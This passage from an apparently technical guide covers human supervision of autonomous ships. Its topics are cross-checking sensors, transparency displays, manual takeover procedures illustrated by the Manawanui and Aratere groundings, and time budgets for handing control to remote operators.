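The best independent checks compare two sources that would not fail in the same way. To check visibility, the operator can pick a buoy that the radar places at 1.3 miles and look for it on the camera. If the buoy should be in view but is not, either visibility is below 1.3 miles or something is wrong with the camera. Checking a second camera will usually show which. The visibility sensor may not have reported either problem.

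The same method works for position. A GPS error shifts the ship on the chart, but the radar still measures the real coast, so the two coastlines don't match when the radar picture is laid over the chart. For traffic, the operator can compare the vessels on the system's list with those on the camera and the radar. If a yacht is on the camera but not on the list, the system will plan as if the yacht were not there.

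These checks also meet UK item 1.08, which requires the operator to recognise when an automated function needs intervention. Each check takes about a minute, and a display can make it easier or harder.

### Whether it helps to show the system's reasoning

Designers call a display *transparent* if it shows the operator what the automation has detected, what it intends to do and why. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) found 17 controlled experiments on transparency in safety-critical work.

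In a 2024 experiment reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system. The researchers used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. They also set four levels of transparency, which varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

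More transparency improved the navigators' situational awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed the navigators down whatever the display showed. The exception was that navigators with a transparent display still understood the system's reasoning well in complex traffic, which is the most useful result for a remote operator. However, they took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise care in time-critical uses.

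More preparation also went into these displays than into most. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators, then developed the displays in workshops with five. A company that simply puts every internal variable on the screen should not expect the same result.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tried a more selective display. Their collision avoidance system adds up penalties for each possible manoeuvre, such as for collision risk, breaking the collision regulations and leaving the planned route, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The display compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative and gives the one reason that counted most in its favour.

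Suppose, using invented figures, that holding course receives 70 penalty points for collision risk and none for leaving the route, while a turn to starboard receives 10 for risk and 25 for leaving the route. The turn is the better option because its total is lower, at 35 points against 70. Its biggest advantage is the 60 fewer points for risk, which the display converts into a passing distance because a navigator cannot use "60 points".

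Four experienced officers each judged four encounters in a session of 30 to 45 minutes. Their answers suggest that the comparisons help people understand the system's goals and are most valuable when several vessels are involved, but can add to mental workload. Four people are enough to find problems with a design, but far too few to measure its benefit.

The method is weak for an operator who has to catch mistakes, because the explanation always supports the system's choice. By definition, it includes only the costs on which the chosen manoeuvre beats the alternative. The 25 points for leaving the route never appear in the text, although the operator can see the change of course in a table. Jose and colleagues also gave the simulated system the exact positions of all other vessels. If a system at sea misses a yacht, its explanation will be just as convincing, and it will be correct for the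 vessels the system has detected.

The list of what the system has detected therefore helps an operator recognise a limit more than the reasons for the system's choice do, because the operator can check the list against the camera. A plain display of each margin, such as "visibility 1.3 miles, limit 1.0, falling", would be better still. Neither study tested such a display, though the experiment would be inexpensive.

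### Whether more information overloads the operator

Many people who design or work in control rooms would object to all of this, saying that operators already have too much to look at and that each new panel makes it more likely that someone will miss the one that matters.

The evidence supports part of the objection. The experiment with 34 navigators found no increase in workload, although a sample of that size could miss a small effect. The four officers' comments suggest that workload did increase, but they are much weaker evidence on this point. Both results are consistent with the finding that reading the reasons takes time, which is harmful when the next turn is due in twenty seconds but not when it is ten minutes away.

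*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant control. In the first two, transparency helped people work with automation of individual components. In the third, the automation took control of the plant and carried out whole procedures, and this benefit did not appear. A collision avoidance system that plans and steers by itself looks more like the third case. The navigators' results show that transparency can improve understanding even of such a system, but operators who understand it better may not be better at controlling what it does.

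Zhang and colleagues propose adapting the display to the operator, using software that estimates the operator's workload and adjusts what it explains and when. This is attractive, but it adds another automated function with its own limits, and an error could hide information from a busy operator when it is most needed. Jose and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of giving explanations on demand or only in certain situations. On present evidence that is the better choice, provided that the margins to the limits and the state of the link always stay on the screen, since operators will not ask about a problem they have not noticed.

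### Quiet watches and over-reliance

A good display does not help an operator who has stopped looking at it, and any reliable alert gives the operator less reason to look. Suppose, for illustration, that collision avoidance leaves its ODD once every 100 hours and that the monitor detects 95% of these exits. The operator then has to notice one exit unaided every 2,000 hours, or every 500 four-hour watches. Someone who stands five watches a week would go almost two years between them. If engineers improve the monitor to 99%, the gap grows to nearly ten years. The ship is safer, but the operator has even less reason to keep checking.

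Crewed ships have run aground even though they had instruments that would have shown the navigation error. The cargo ship *Priscilla* ran aground in 2018 after the officer, alone on watch at night, stopped monitoring the passage. In 2023 the ferry *Marco Polo* went off course and grounded off Sweden while its officers relied on a faulty GPS.

The existing job closest to remote supervision is probably that of the vessel traffic service operator, who monitors shipping from a shore station. *Fatigue as a key human factor in complex sociotechnical systems* links rising fatigue in these operators to falling vigilance and warns that they cannot always regulate their own fatigue. A company should therefore not rely on tired operators to report themselves.

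A second person may help an operator recognise that a limit is near. *Neurophysiological Assessment of An Innovative Maritime Safety System* tested chief officers in a bridge simulator, in a Dover Strait scenario, with and without a lookout beside them. They reacted significantly faster and performed significantly better with the lookout. The comparison can't separate the effect of company from the effect of a second person watching, and a busy bridge in the Dover Strait is very different from a quiet night in an office. Still, the result is a reason not to leave one operator alone in a ROC just because the automation does most of the work.

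Display experiments lasting under an hour cannot establish whether transparency keeps people attentive. Transparency might even encourage over-reliance, because people easily believe a system that always gives a good reason. The IMO says that the design of watchkeeping duties should maintain "operational attentiveness", but does not suggest how.

A supervisor can test an operator's situational awareness during a watch by asking them to look away from the screen and say how many vessels are within six miles and which limit is closest. This resembles SAGAT, a standard test in which the experimenter stops a simulation and asks what is going on, except that the watch continues. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues used SAGAT several times on each helmsman during simulated passages in the Baltic.

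Operators can do much the same for themselves by logging the visibility, traffic count and link delay every half hour, with the limit beside each figure. They should take the figures from their own checks, such as looking for the buoy on the camera, because copying them from the status page only records the system's own assessment.

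## Taking manual control, step by step

The coastal cargo ship is in fog again, with visibility at 0.8 miles, collision avoidance outside its ODD and a good link, so the operator has to take over. IMO leaves the procedure for this to the company's safety management system. A workable one has seven steps:

| Step | On the cargo ship |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm which function has failed and which mode is active | Collision avoidance is outside its limits, and the navigation system is still steering |
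| 2. Choose one function, the whole ship or a fallback state | Take over collision avoidance, and steering and speed with it |
| 3. Check that the link can carry manual control | The delay is a steady 180 milliseconds, and the limit is 500 |
| 4. Take control and confirm that the station has it | The display reads "manual, station 2", and the rudder follows a small order |
| 5. Steady the ship | Hold the heading and slow to 8 knots |
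| 6. Tell the master and other ships | The master hears at once, nearby ships by radio |
| 7. Hand back or stay in manual | Keep steering until visibility is well above 1 mile |

If a trawler is close ahead, the operator can wait until the ship is clear to find out what caused the failure. But the operator needs to check the control mode immediately, because a steering order may do nothing while the automation still controls the rudder.

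### Finding out what is steering

HMNZS *Manawanui*, a crewed New Zealand navy ship, ran onto a reef off Samoa during a survey on 5 October 2024 and sank the next day. All 75 people on board survived. DCN's *Human error caused Manawanui loss* describes a routine turn to starboard, from a course of 340° towards the east, in which the ship did not respond as intended. DCN reports that shortly before the turn, the ship was about half a nautical mile from the reef and heading for it at 6 knots, a speed at which it would cover that distance in about five minutes.

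In New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024), the Chief of Navy says the incident was directly caused by a series of human errors that left the ship's autopilot on. The crew did not realise this and thought the thruster controls had failed. They tried to change course with the azimuth thrusters, swivelling propellers that also steer the ship, but gCaptain reports that this had no effect in autopilot mode. They also did not check that the ship was under manual control, according to ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship*.

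The court also found deficiencies in the training and qualifications of key people involved, and instructions or procedures that were lacking, according to New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). Training and experience are among the court's 12 contributing factors. The report itself, New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, defines a contributing factor as one that made the accident more likely, and a direct cause as one without which it would not have happened. The court therefore did not find that better training would certainly have saved the ship.

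The crew understandably mistook an engaged autopilot for a broken thruster, because in both cases the operator moves the lever and the ship continues as before. But nothing they did about a thruster fault would have released the autopilot.

A remote operator has more ways to make this mistake. The navigation system, another desk in the ROC or a second ROC may have control. The link may also have lost the order, or delayed it so that a healthy ship briefly appears not to respond. Nobody ashore can walk aft to see whether the steering gear is moving.

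The operator can find the fault by following an order along its path to the ship:

| What the operator sees | Likely explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows that something else has control | The takeover has not happened | Take control |
| The station has control, but the ship does not confirm the order | The link has failed in the outward direction | Switch to the backup link or rely on the fallback state |
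| The ship confirms the order, but the rudder does not move | Another controller is blocking it, or the steering gear has failed | Check the mode again, then use the independent override |
| The rudder moves, but the heading does not change | Too little speed, or strong wind or current | Use a bow thruster or a short burst of engine power |

This only works if the display shows the order, the ship's confirmation and the actual rudder angle separately. A display that shows only the order would look normal in all four rows.

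UK item 9.01 requires the operator to apply failure mode and effects analysis during a failure. In this method, engineers examine how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Nobody can do this while a ship is heading for a reef, so the sensible reading is that engineers do the analysis beforehand and the operator uses the results, perhaps as a table like the one above.

Software could also raise an alert when somebody moves a control that has no effect in the current mode. An alert such as "Thruster order ignored, autopilot has control" would have immediately shown the *Manawanui* crew that their diagnosis was wrong.

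### One function, the whole ship or a fallback state

Taking over a single function disturbs the ship least. The rest of the automation keeps working, and the operator can concentrate on the traffic. The drawback is that some functions overlap, such as collision avoidance and route execution. IMO expects the navigation system to coordinate with other systems to prevent "conflicting operational commands", but the operator still has to know which functions transfer together.

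Taking control of the whole ship makes the most sense when the cause of the problem is unclear, or when several functions depend on whatever has failed. A GPS error, for instance, can corrupt the route, the chart position and the speed at once. Taking full control adds to the operator's workload, since they must handle the engines, the lookout and the radio as well as the steering, so it is a good time to call a colleague.

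A fallback state needs the least skill at the moment of use. Under IMO's Code its response should be predefined and testable, and a risk assessment should have shown that it keeps things from getting worse. A manual manoeuvre that an operator improvises in fog has had no such scrutiny. On the other hand, the designers chose the fallback without knowing where the ship would be when it was needed. The safer choice depends on the situation:

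| Situation | Usually safer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fog, good link, few ships about | Take over | The operator can see enough at 8 knots, and the ship stays on passage |
| Link getting worse in open water | Fallback state | Manual steering could fail halfway through a turn |
| Operator already steering another ship | A colleague, otherwise fallback | One person can't steer both properly |
| Camera frozen, radar doubtful | Fallback state, if there is room | The operator would be steering by an old picture |
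| Vessel crossing close ahead | Take over | The ship may not stop in time |
| GPS wrong | Take over the whole ship | Holding position may rely on the same GPS |
| Intruder in the ROC's computer systems | Fallback state, or control from elsewhere | The operator's own station may be compromised |

Ships take longer to stop than people expect. When the New Zealand ferry *Aratere* turned towards the shore in June 2024, it was travelling at 13 knots when the master ordered both engines full astern. According to the Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Maritime inquiry MO-2024-204* (2026), the port propeller took 21 seconds to start turning astern and the starboard one, already on reduced power, took 38. At a steady 13 knots, a ship covers about 140 metres in 21 seconds.

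A fallback state is therefore safer than manual steering when the operator can't see or control well enough and the ship has room to stop and somewhere safe to wait. If the ship lacks room but the link is still good, the operator can do both, first steering clear of the channel and then ordering the fallback. An operator who is in doubt can slow the ship down, which is compatible with all three choices. The collision regulations also require a ship to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess a situation.

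The rules should be clearer about whether the operator may order a fallback early. The Code defines a fallback state as one that a ship enters when it *cannot* stay within its envelope. The UK's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* has the operator identify situations in which the vessel "must" enter a safe state. Neither wording covers an operator who could probably steer but thinks stopping would be wiser. The company should list "operator's decision" in the MASS Record as one of the conditions for entering a fallback state. Otherwise, a cautious operator may hesitate for fear of having to justify delaying the voyage.

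An emergency stop (UK item 9.03) differs from a fallback state that holds position, which needs the thrusters running. If the stop cuts the propulsion, the ship drifts on, and its rudder loses most of its effect because the propeller no longer pushes water past it. An operator who presses the stop button first may have to restart machinery before the ship can hold itself off a shoal.

### Checking the link before relying on it

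The operator should check the communications link before taking control. Manual steering requires a better link than supervision does, so a link that was adequate for supervision may not be adequate for steering. If the link fails after the operator takes control, the operator can't steer the ship, and the navigation system may not be steering it either.

A clear picture shows that data are arriving from the ship, but the connection carrying orders to the ship can still fail. The operator can check both directions by sending a test message that the ship returns. The operator should also look at the delay over the past few minutes, because steering is harder when the delay swings between 100 and 480 milliseconds than when it stays at 300.

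IMO expects the connection to keep its capacity after any single failure. If the cargo ship has two links and loses one, the delay is still normal and the ship is still within its operating limits, but losing the second link will cut the ship off from the operator. That risk is acceptable for a short turn in open water, but a single link is a poor basis for an hour of manual control in a narrow channel.

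UK item 2.12 covers changing to another communication system and verifying that it works. The operator should preferably do this before the takeover, because even a short gap mid-turn can leave the rudder wherever the last order put it. The operator should also know what the ship will do with that order if the link drops, since a ship that circles for 30 seconds needs more room than one that steadies. Some designs might hold the rudder at 10° until a timer runs out, while others might straighten up or enter a fallback state at once.

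### Taking control and being sure of it

Under paragraph III/16.5, it should be possible to override the navigation system from any location where someone can control navigation. The override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and allow an operator to take control immediately. The crew of *Aratere* tried a device with none of these qualities before trying one that had them all.

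The ferry had been back in service for three weeks with a new steering control system. Soon after it left Picton with 48 people on board, the officer acting as pilot pressed "execute" on the autopilot to begin a 3° turn. But the ferry had passed the waypoint for that turn 36 seconds earlier, and the autopilot had moved on to the next turn, which was 34°, so it steered the ferry towards the shore. About half a minute later, the master noticed and ordered the helmsperson to take the wheel and steer hard to port.

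The helmsperson pressed the takeover button and turned the wheel, but the autopilot kept control. As the Transport Accident Investigation Commission explains, the new system transferred control between consoles only if their rudder orders were within 2° of each other. Otherwise someone had to hold the wheel's button down for five seconds. Nobody had trained the crew on either feature.

The matching rule was particularly awkward here because the autopilot had begun the turn with 9° of starboard rudder. To match it, the helmsperson would have had to turn the wheel towards the shore before pressing the button. Turning it to port, the natural way to steer away from the shore, made the mismatch larger.

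Two small tillers on another console were connected directly to the steering system and overrode everything else. The crew used them about a minute after the master noticed the turn. The ship was aground and stopped 44 seconds later. The investigators found no evidence that a fault in the steering system had contributed.

| Quality in III/16.5 | Wheel and takeover button | Tillers |
|---|---|---|
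| Simple | No, it had two conditions that the crew did not know | Yes, push the lever the way the rudder should go |
| Independent | No, it worked through the steering control system | Yes, it had a direct connection to the steering |
| Immediate | Only if the rudder orders matched, otherwise five seconds | Yes |

A ship with a good override can still run aground, because people in a hurry reach for the control they use every day. The safest arrangement is for operators to use the independent override in every routine takeover. UK item 9.11 requires operators only to explain what a manual override is for and recognise when to use it, not to operate one, so *Aratere*'s officers could probably have passed it.

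After the accident, the crew also found that the five-second method worked at the wheel but did not work as expected when they transferred control to the bridge wings. A company should therefore test the override from every steering station, including the spare desk.

It is harder to make an override independent of the system it overrides when the operator is ashore. A separate switch on the ship can disconnect the navigation computer even if its software has frozen, which is the most likely fault, but the order to operate that switch still travels over a communications link. If the operator's own control station freezes, the override has to come from another desk by another route. A colleague who must type a password before taking over does not have an immediate override, so one solution is to keep the spare station logged in and restrict who can enter the room.

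#### Moving control from one place to another

An override takes control from a system. A transfer moves it from one place to another, for instance between two desks, from the ship to the ROC or to a backup ROC. Under III/18.2.5, a safe transfer has these features:

- The stations and the ship can exchange and synchronise all the necessary information.
- It still works during a failure or an emergency at the ROC or the control station.
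- Nobody can exercise control from more than one location at the same time.
- Displays in the ROC and on board clearly show where control is.
- The ship is never without control while the transfer takes place.

The third point makes sense if it means one location *per function*. Read literally, it would forbid an engineer on board from running the engines while a navigator ashore steers, which the Code allows elsewhere because it allocates each function separately. If two people could steer at once, they could give opposite orders, and the ship would follow whichever arrived last.

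The second point means that a station must sometimes be able to take control without the other station's consent. UK items 3.03 and 3.04 refer to giving and taking control, which suggests that both operators agree to the transfer, but an operator who has collapsed can't hand over control. A forced transfer should still sound an alert at the old station, in case its operator is fit and in the middle of turning the ship.

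Making a transfer of control smooth can also make it slower. *Aratere*'s 2° rule was presumably meant to stop the rudder from jumping when control changed hands. Electronic controls can prevent this without delaying the transfer, because the new station copies the ship's current rudder angle and engine setting at the moment it takes over. The operator then starts from those settings.

The fourth point requires the display to show the *location* of control, but *Manawanui* shows that this is not enough. Her crew knew that they and the autopilot were both on the bridge. They were wrong about the mode. "Station 2 has control" could mean that the person at station 2 is steering by hand or is watching the automation steer. A useful display shows both location and mode, in the same place and in large letters.

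The operator should then test whether the takeover worked. A rudder order of 3° to one side, held for a few seconds, hardly moves the ship but shows whether the rudder responds. If it doesn't, the takeover has not happened, even if the display shows that it has.

### Steadying the ship and handling it by screen

The operator first aims to get the ship on a steady heading, at a manageable speed, with nothing close ahead, before returning to the route. An operator who has just taken control has an incomplete picture of the traffic, so an immediate large turn could avoid a trawler but hit a yacht beside it. If a hazard is too close to steady the ship first, the operator starts with the avoiding turn.

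The choice of steering mode matters more ashore than on a bridge. Three common ones behave differently when the link is poor:

| Steering mode | What the operator orders | Effect of a late or lost order |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | A rudder angle, such as 10° to port | The rudder stops at the right angle, but stays there if the next order never arrives |
| Non-follow-up | Movement to port or starboard while holding a lever | The rudder keeps moving until the release arrives |
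| Heading control | A heading, such as 045° | The ship keeps to the last heading without further orders |

If the rudder moves at 3° a second and the order takes 0.4 seconds to arrive, a non-follow-up rudder goes 1.2° further than intended. With a two-second delay, it goes 6° too far. The tillers that worked best on *Aratere*'s bridge would therefore be the worst way to steer a ship from ashore for any length of time, though still valuable as a last resort. Heading control is usually the best choice for steadying the ship, unless the heading controller is the part that failed. It is still an automatic function, so the display should not simply call it "manual". UK item 8.03 requires the operator to know the limits of each mode and to change between them.

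A delay also makes operators more likely to oversteer. The operator orders 5° of rudder, sees nothing happen and orders 10°. By the time the picture shows the ship turning, it is turning too fast. The operator can avoid this by giving one order and waiting for its effect before deciding on the next. Half a second of delay makes little difference on a large ship, which may take many seconds to begin a turn, but on a small survey boat it may be most of the response time.

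UK item 8.06 lists the manoeuvres an operator has to manage "within and beyond visual line of sight". The first on the list, and one of the hardest, is holding a heading at slow speed. A rudder steers by deflecting water, and its force is roughly proportional to the square of the water's speed. If a ship slows from 8 knots to 4 and its propeller slows in proportion, it has about a quarter of the steering force, while the wind pushes on its side as hard as before.

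Ship handlers deal with this by putting the rudder over and giving a short burst ahead on the engine. The propeller drives water past the rudder and turns the ship before it gains much speed. When the operator is ashore, a constant delay makes the burst start and end late but does not change its length. A varying delay can turn five seconds of power into eight, and a link that drops during the burst could leave the engine running ahead. The ship should end the burst by itself if no new order arrives.

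The list also includes steering by relative bearings and fixed points on land. This works well with a camera because the operator doesn't have to judge distance. If a beacon stays in line with a church tower behind it, the ship is on the line through both. If the two drift apart, wind or current is pushing the ship sideways. The operator does need to know where the camera points, because a camera that has slipped 5° from the ship's centreline puts every relative bearing out by 5°.

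Berthing is the last manoeuvre on the list. The framework does not mention cameras there, but an operator beyond visual line of sight relies mostly on them. If the ship is slow enough, judging the gap in a flat picture is a bigger problem than delay. At half a knot the ship moves about 26 centimetres a second, so a two-second delay amounts to about half a metre. UK item 8.01 requires the operator to allow for the display's effect on depth perception. Distance sensors at the bow and stern are more reliable than the eye, and they also show when the ship is swinging, because one end closes faster than the other.

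The operator also needs a point at which to abandon the approach. While the ship is still a few metres off, it can stop and move away. Closer than that, it has to rely on its fenders, which must absorb four times as much energy at one knot as at half a knot, because energy rises with the square of speed. IMO adds that remote operators should consider the people and structures involved in mooring. Someone on the quay may be handling a line in the camera's blind spot, so an operator who loses sight or radio contact should stop.

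### Telling the master and other ships

The operator should tell the master about the takeover as soon as the operator's hands are free, or while taking control if they share a room. One sentence is enough to say what failed, what the operator has taken over and what the ship is doing. The master can then intervene, or take the radio so that the operator can steer.

Saying things aloud also catches errors. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission concluded that if the pilot on the ferry *Aratere* had announced the use of the autopilot, the master would have had a better chance of noticing that the ship had already passed the waypoint. The ferry's procedures called for closed-loop communication, in which the listener repeats a message and the speaker confirms it. In a ROC, the same method makes it clear who is steering after a transfer. The operator handing over control names the ship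 and the function, and the operator taking over repeats them. The first operator keeps watching until the second has confirmed that the ship responds.

Other ships mostly need to know what the autonomous ship will do next. Under the Code, a MASS has no privilege over conventional ships, so announcing that nobody is on board does not oblige them to give way. If the operator can steer normally, the ship may not need to announce that it is slowing down. A ship stopping in a fairway should report its position and intentions to nearby vessels and the local vessel traffic service.

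The collision regulations give the status "not under command" to a vessel that exceptional circumstances prevent from keeping out of the way. Such a vessel shows two red lights at night and two black balls by day. A ship holding position on its thrusters may or may not qualify, depending on whether anyone can still move it. An operator ashore can easily switch on the lights, but the ship needs a mechanism for hoisting the balls remotely.

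The radio call usually goes out through the ship's own radio, so if the link fails, the ROC may be unable to make the call or steer the ship. The ROC therefore needs another way to reach the traffic service, even if it is only a telephone with the number posted nearby.

### Handing back, and leaving a fallback state

The operator should hand a function back to the automation only when conditions are within the function's limits by a clear margin. If visibility around the cargo ship varies between 0.9 and 1.1 miles, switching at exactly 1 mile would change control every few minutes, with a chance of confusion each time. Waiting until visibility has stayed at or above 1.5 miles for ten minutes avoids this. The operator may then have to steer by hand for the rest of the watch, in which case the master should arrange relief.

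Before handing control back to the automation, the operator has to find out what it will do next. *Aratere*'s autopilot followed its program, but for a waypoint the crew were not thinking about. If the operator had steered past a waypoint while avoiding the fishing boats, the cargo ship's navigation system might likewise turn back towards the missed point or cut across a shoal to the following one. The display should show the next turn, and the operator should compare it with the chart before pressing anything.

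Under III/16.4.1.1, the navigation system should not be able to use a modified voyage plan until the master has verified and approved it. An operator who has left the planned track can steer back to it manually and then return control to the system. If returning to the track is no longer sensible, the operator keeps steering while the master checks the new plan.

Leaving a fallback state takes longer because the situation around the ship has changed while it stood still. While the ship waits, the operator has to keep watching its position and the traffic, because even a ship that holds position perfectly can be in the way of another vessel, such as a ferry. UK item 6.05 covers this monitoring.

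To recover the ship, the operator first checks that the original cause has gone. On the cargo ship, a link delay that has returned to 200 milliseconds is low enough for manual steering, even though the fog still rules out automatic collision avoidance. The link should have been steady for several minutes, since one good reading is not enough. The operator then sets the engine order to zero, takes control, tests the rudder or thrusters and looks all round before moving off. If the ship has anchored, the anchor must also be raised, and a burst of engine power may only drag it if it is still on the bottom.

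## How long a takeover takes and how much time there is

An operator can carry out every step of a takeover correctly and still finish too late. Under paragraph II/8.7.4 of the IMO Code, crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. Under paragraph II/10.7.3, on software, they should also be able to take over "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption". Neither paragraph specifies a length of time.

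The collision regulations require a ship to act "in ample time" to avoid another. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, lists this phrase among the expressions that programmers will find hard to turn into parameters. An officer on a bridge can judge what counts as ample time, but a company that sets the range of an alert has to pick a number. It can work out that number with a time budget, which compares the time the operator needs with the time the situation allows.

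### Adding up the seconds

The two sides of the budget are:

time needed = noticing + understanding + transferring control + link delay + ship's response

time available = distance left before the action must take effect ÷ closing speed

Suppose two ships meet head-on, each making 12 knots. The autonomous one alerts its operator when they are 2 nautical miles apart, and its turn must take effect by the time they are 1 mile apart. They approach each other at 24 knots, so they cover that mile in 150 seconds. The times in the table are illustrative:

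| Part | Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 | The operator hears the alert and turns to the right screen |
| Understanding | 60 | The operator finds the other ship, looks for anything else nearby and decides what to do |
| Transferring control | 10 | The operator takes control and checks that the station has it |
| Link delay | 1 | The picture travels ashore and the order travels back |
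| Ship's response | 30 | The rudder moves and the ship starts to turn |
| Total | 111 | |

The operator has 39 seconds to spare. Understanding takes up more than half of the total, and it is also the hardest part to predict. Porathe wonders whether an operator needs "six seconds or six minutes" to get back into the picture, and answers that it depends on how complex the situation is and how far the operator's attention has drifted from it. The next table tries both of his figures, and some in between, as the time for understanding:

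| Time to understand | Total needed | Margin with an alert at 2 miles | Latest workable alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 57 s | 93 s | 1.4 miles |
| 30 s | 81 s | 69 s | 1.5 miles |
| 60 s | 111 s | 39 s | 1.7 miles |
| 99 s | 150 s | 0 | 2.0 miles |
| 3 min | 231 s | 81 s short | 2.5 miles |
| 6 min | 411 s | 261 s short | 3.7 miles |

The operator runs out of time if understanding the situation takes more than 99 seconds. Each extra minute reduces the distance by 0.4 miles at this closing speed, so a company that knows the longest its operators may take can work out how early the alert must come.

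Adding up the times for each stage gives only a rough estimate. The stages overlap in practice, because an operator can slow the ship while still working out what the other ship is doing. But the sum leaves no time for mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button and having to start again. It also leaves out any action by the other ship. In a head-on meeting both ships should turn to starboard, but an operator who relies on the other ship to turn has no margin if it doesn't.

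A company that relied on II/8.7.4 alone could underestimate how long a takeover takes. The provision mentions awareness, responsibility and control, which together take 80 seconds here. The link and the ship's own response add another 31 seconds, so operators given exactly 80 seconds would take control when the ship could no longer turn in time.

### A ferry and a kayak

Distances are much shorter in a harbour. A small ferry with nobody at the controls on board is travelling at 5 knots (2.57 metres a second) when its system alerts the remote operator to a stationary kayak 100 metres ahead. At that speed, the ferry will reach the kayak in 39 seconds, and it needs 15 of those seconds to stop.

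That leaves 24 seconds for everything else. If noticing takes 10 seconds, transferring control 10 and the link 1, as before, the operator has 3 seconds to understand the situation. If understanding it took the 60 seconds allowed on the ship, the operator would need 96 seconds in all, well over twice the time available.

The calculation is slightly pessimistic because the ferry covers less ground while braking than at full speed. If it slows down evenly, the operator gains 7 or 8 seconds. But if the kayak is heading towards the ferry at 3 knots, the gap closes at 8 knots and the 39 seconds fall to 24, which more than cancels the gain from braking.

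A takeover can therefore be difficult even at low speed. The ferry moves at less than half the speed of the ship, but its operator has far less time because the system raises the alert much closer to the hazard.

### What experiments and captains' memories add

Invented times can show how a time budget works, but few measured times exist from which to build a real one. This gap matters because, in the review of 100 studies discussed earlier, which Zhang and Xu (2025) also describe in a preprint, unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

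The most useful experiment so far is in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, by Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024). In a simulator, 32 people each dealt with two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the event and passed control to the operator. In the second, the operator had to detect it and take control unprompted. The researchers varied five things:

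| What varied | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Gamer or navigator | Neither group did better than the other |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |
| Vessels supervised | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support | With or without | Worse without |

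The last three rows all affect whether the operator has enough time. A shorter window reduces the time available, while extra vessels and the lack of decision support probably increase the time needed to understand the situation. The second row offers only limited reassurance, because half an hour is a short watch.

Five factors with two settings each make 32 combinations, so a complete design would have had one participant in each. That is enough to compare 16 people who had 20 seconds with 16 who had 60, but not to learn much about particular combinations, such as a navigator with three vessels and no decision support. The 2023 preprint by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng reported that gamers had an advantage when the researchers looked at skill together with the number of vessels and decision support. The published abstract reports no such advantage, and a company should not choose its operators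 based on either version. All participants faced the prompted event first, so comparing the two events would mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of practice.

The experiment shows that a 20-second window is worse than a 60-second one, but not that 60 seconds is enough. In the head-on example, the operator's share of the work alone took 80 seconds.

Shyshova and colleagues (2024) studied highly automated inland vessels. Their first results, as reported by Christensen and colleagues, suggest that takeovers can be expected to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. If those 20 seconds cover noticing, understanding and transferring control, adding the link delay and the stopping time brings the ferry's total to 36 of the 39 seconds available. Since 20 seconds is the lower end and real harbours are more complex than the scenarios, the ferry should not rely on its operator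 to stop it.

A much longer figure comes from Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), who asked 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. Their *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* treats the ship as if it were autonomous, because from the captain's point of view it runs by itself until somebody calls. The captains gave these averages:

| Situation | Time to reach the bridge and gain awareness | Time they had |
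|---|---|---|
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes | Not asked |
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 minutes | Not asked |
| Most recent emergency call | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful call | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

In the head-on example, three minutes would be too long even without counting the time needed to work the controls. But the survey questions covered getting to the bridge as well as understanding the situation, and a remote operator normally doesn't have to make that trip. (One sentence in the paper's discussion seems to imply that the times exclude the trip, which doesn't fit the questions.) The captains were also estimating from memory, and 47 is a small sample of the profession, as Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge.

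The spread of the answers is more useful than the average. Some captains said they needed up to 10 minutes in an emergency. Nine of the 47 said five minutes, in which a container ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles. The times they gave had almost no correlation with experience (−0.007). This is a reason not to assume that a senior officer will take control quickly, though people's estimates of their own speed are weak evidence either way.

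A time budget based on the average operator is too short for slower ones. If most operators understand the head-on meeting in 60 seconds but one in twenty needs two minutes, one takeover in twenty comes too late. The company should therefore base the budget on a slow time, such as the one that 95% of operators beat on an ordinary night watch.

The captains' comfortable margins also depended on an officer who knew when to call. At a closing speed of 24 knots, two ships get more than 3 miles closer in 8.1 minutes. If an autonomous ship alerts its operator only when it has run out of options, the operator has much less time than a captain called by a good junior officer.

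### Giving the operator a quicker start

If operators spend most of a takeover working out what is happening, a better alert may save more time than a faster link. Porathe describes a screen that appears with the alert and shows only what the operator needs to understand the situation. In his sketch, another ship is approaching on the port bow and should give way. An icon shows that ship as it would look from the bridge, and an orange border means that the operator does not have to act yet. The screen also shows the weather at the ship, the system's analysis, its proposed action, and alternatives that the operator can select with a click.

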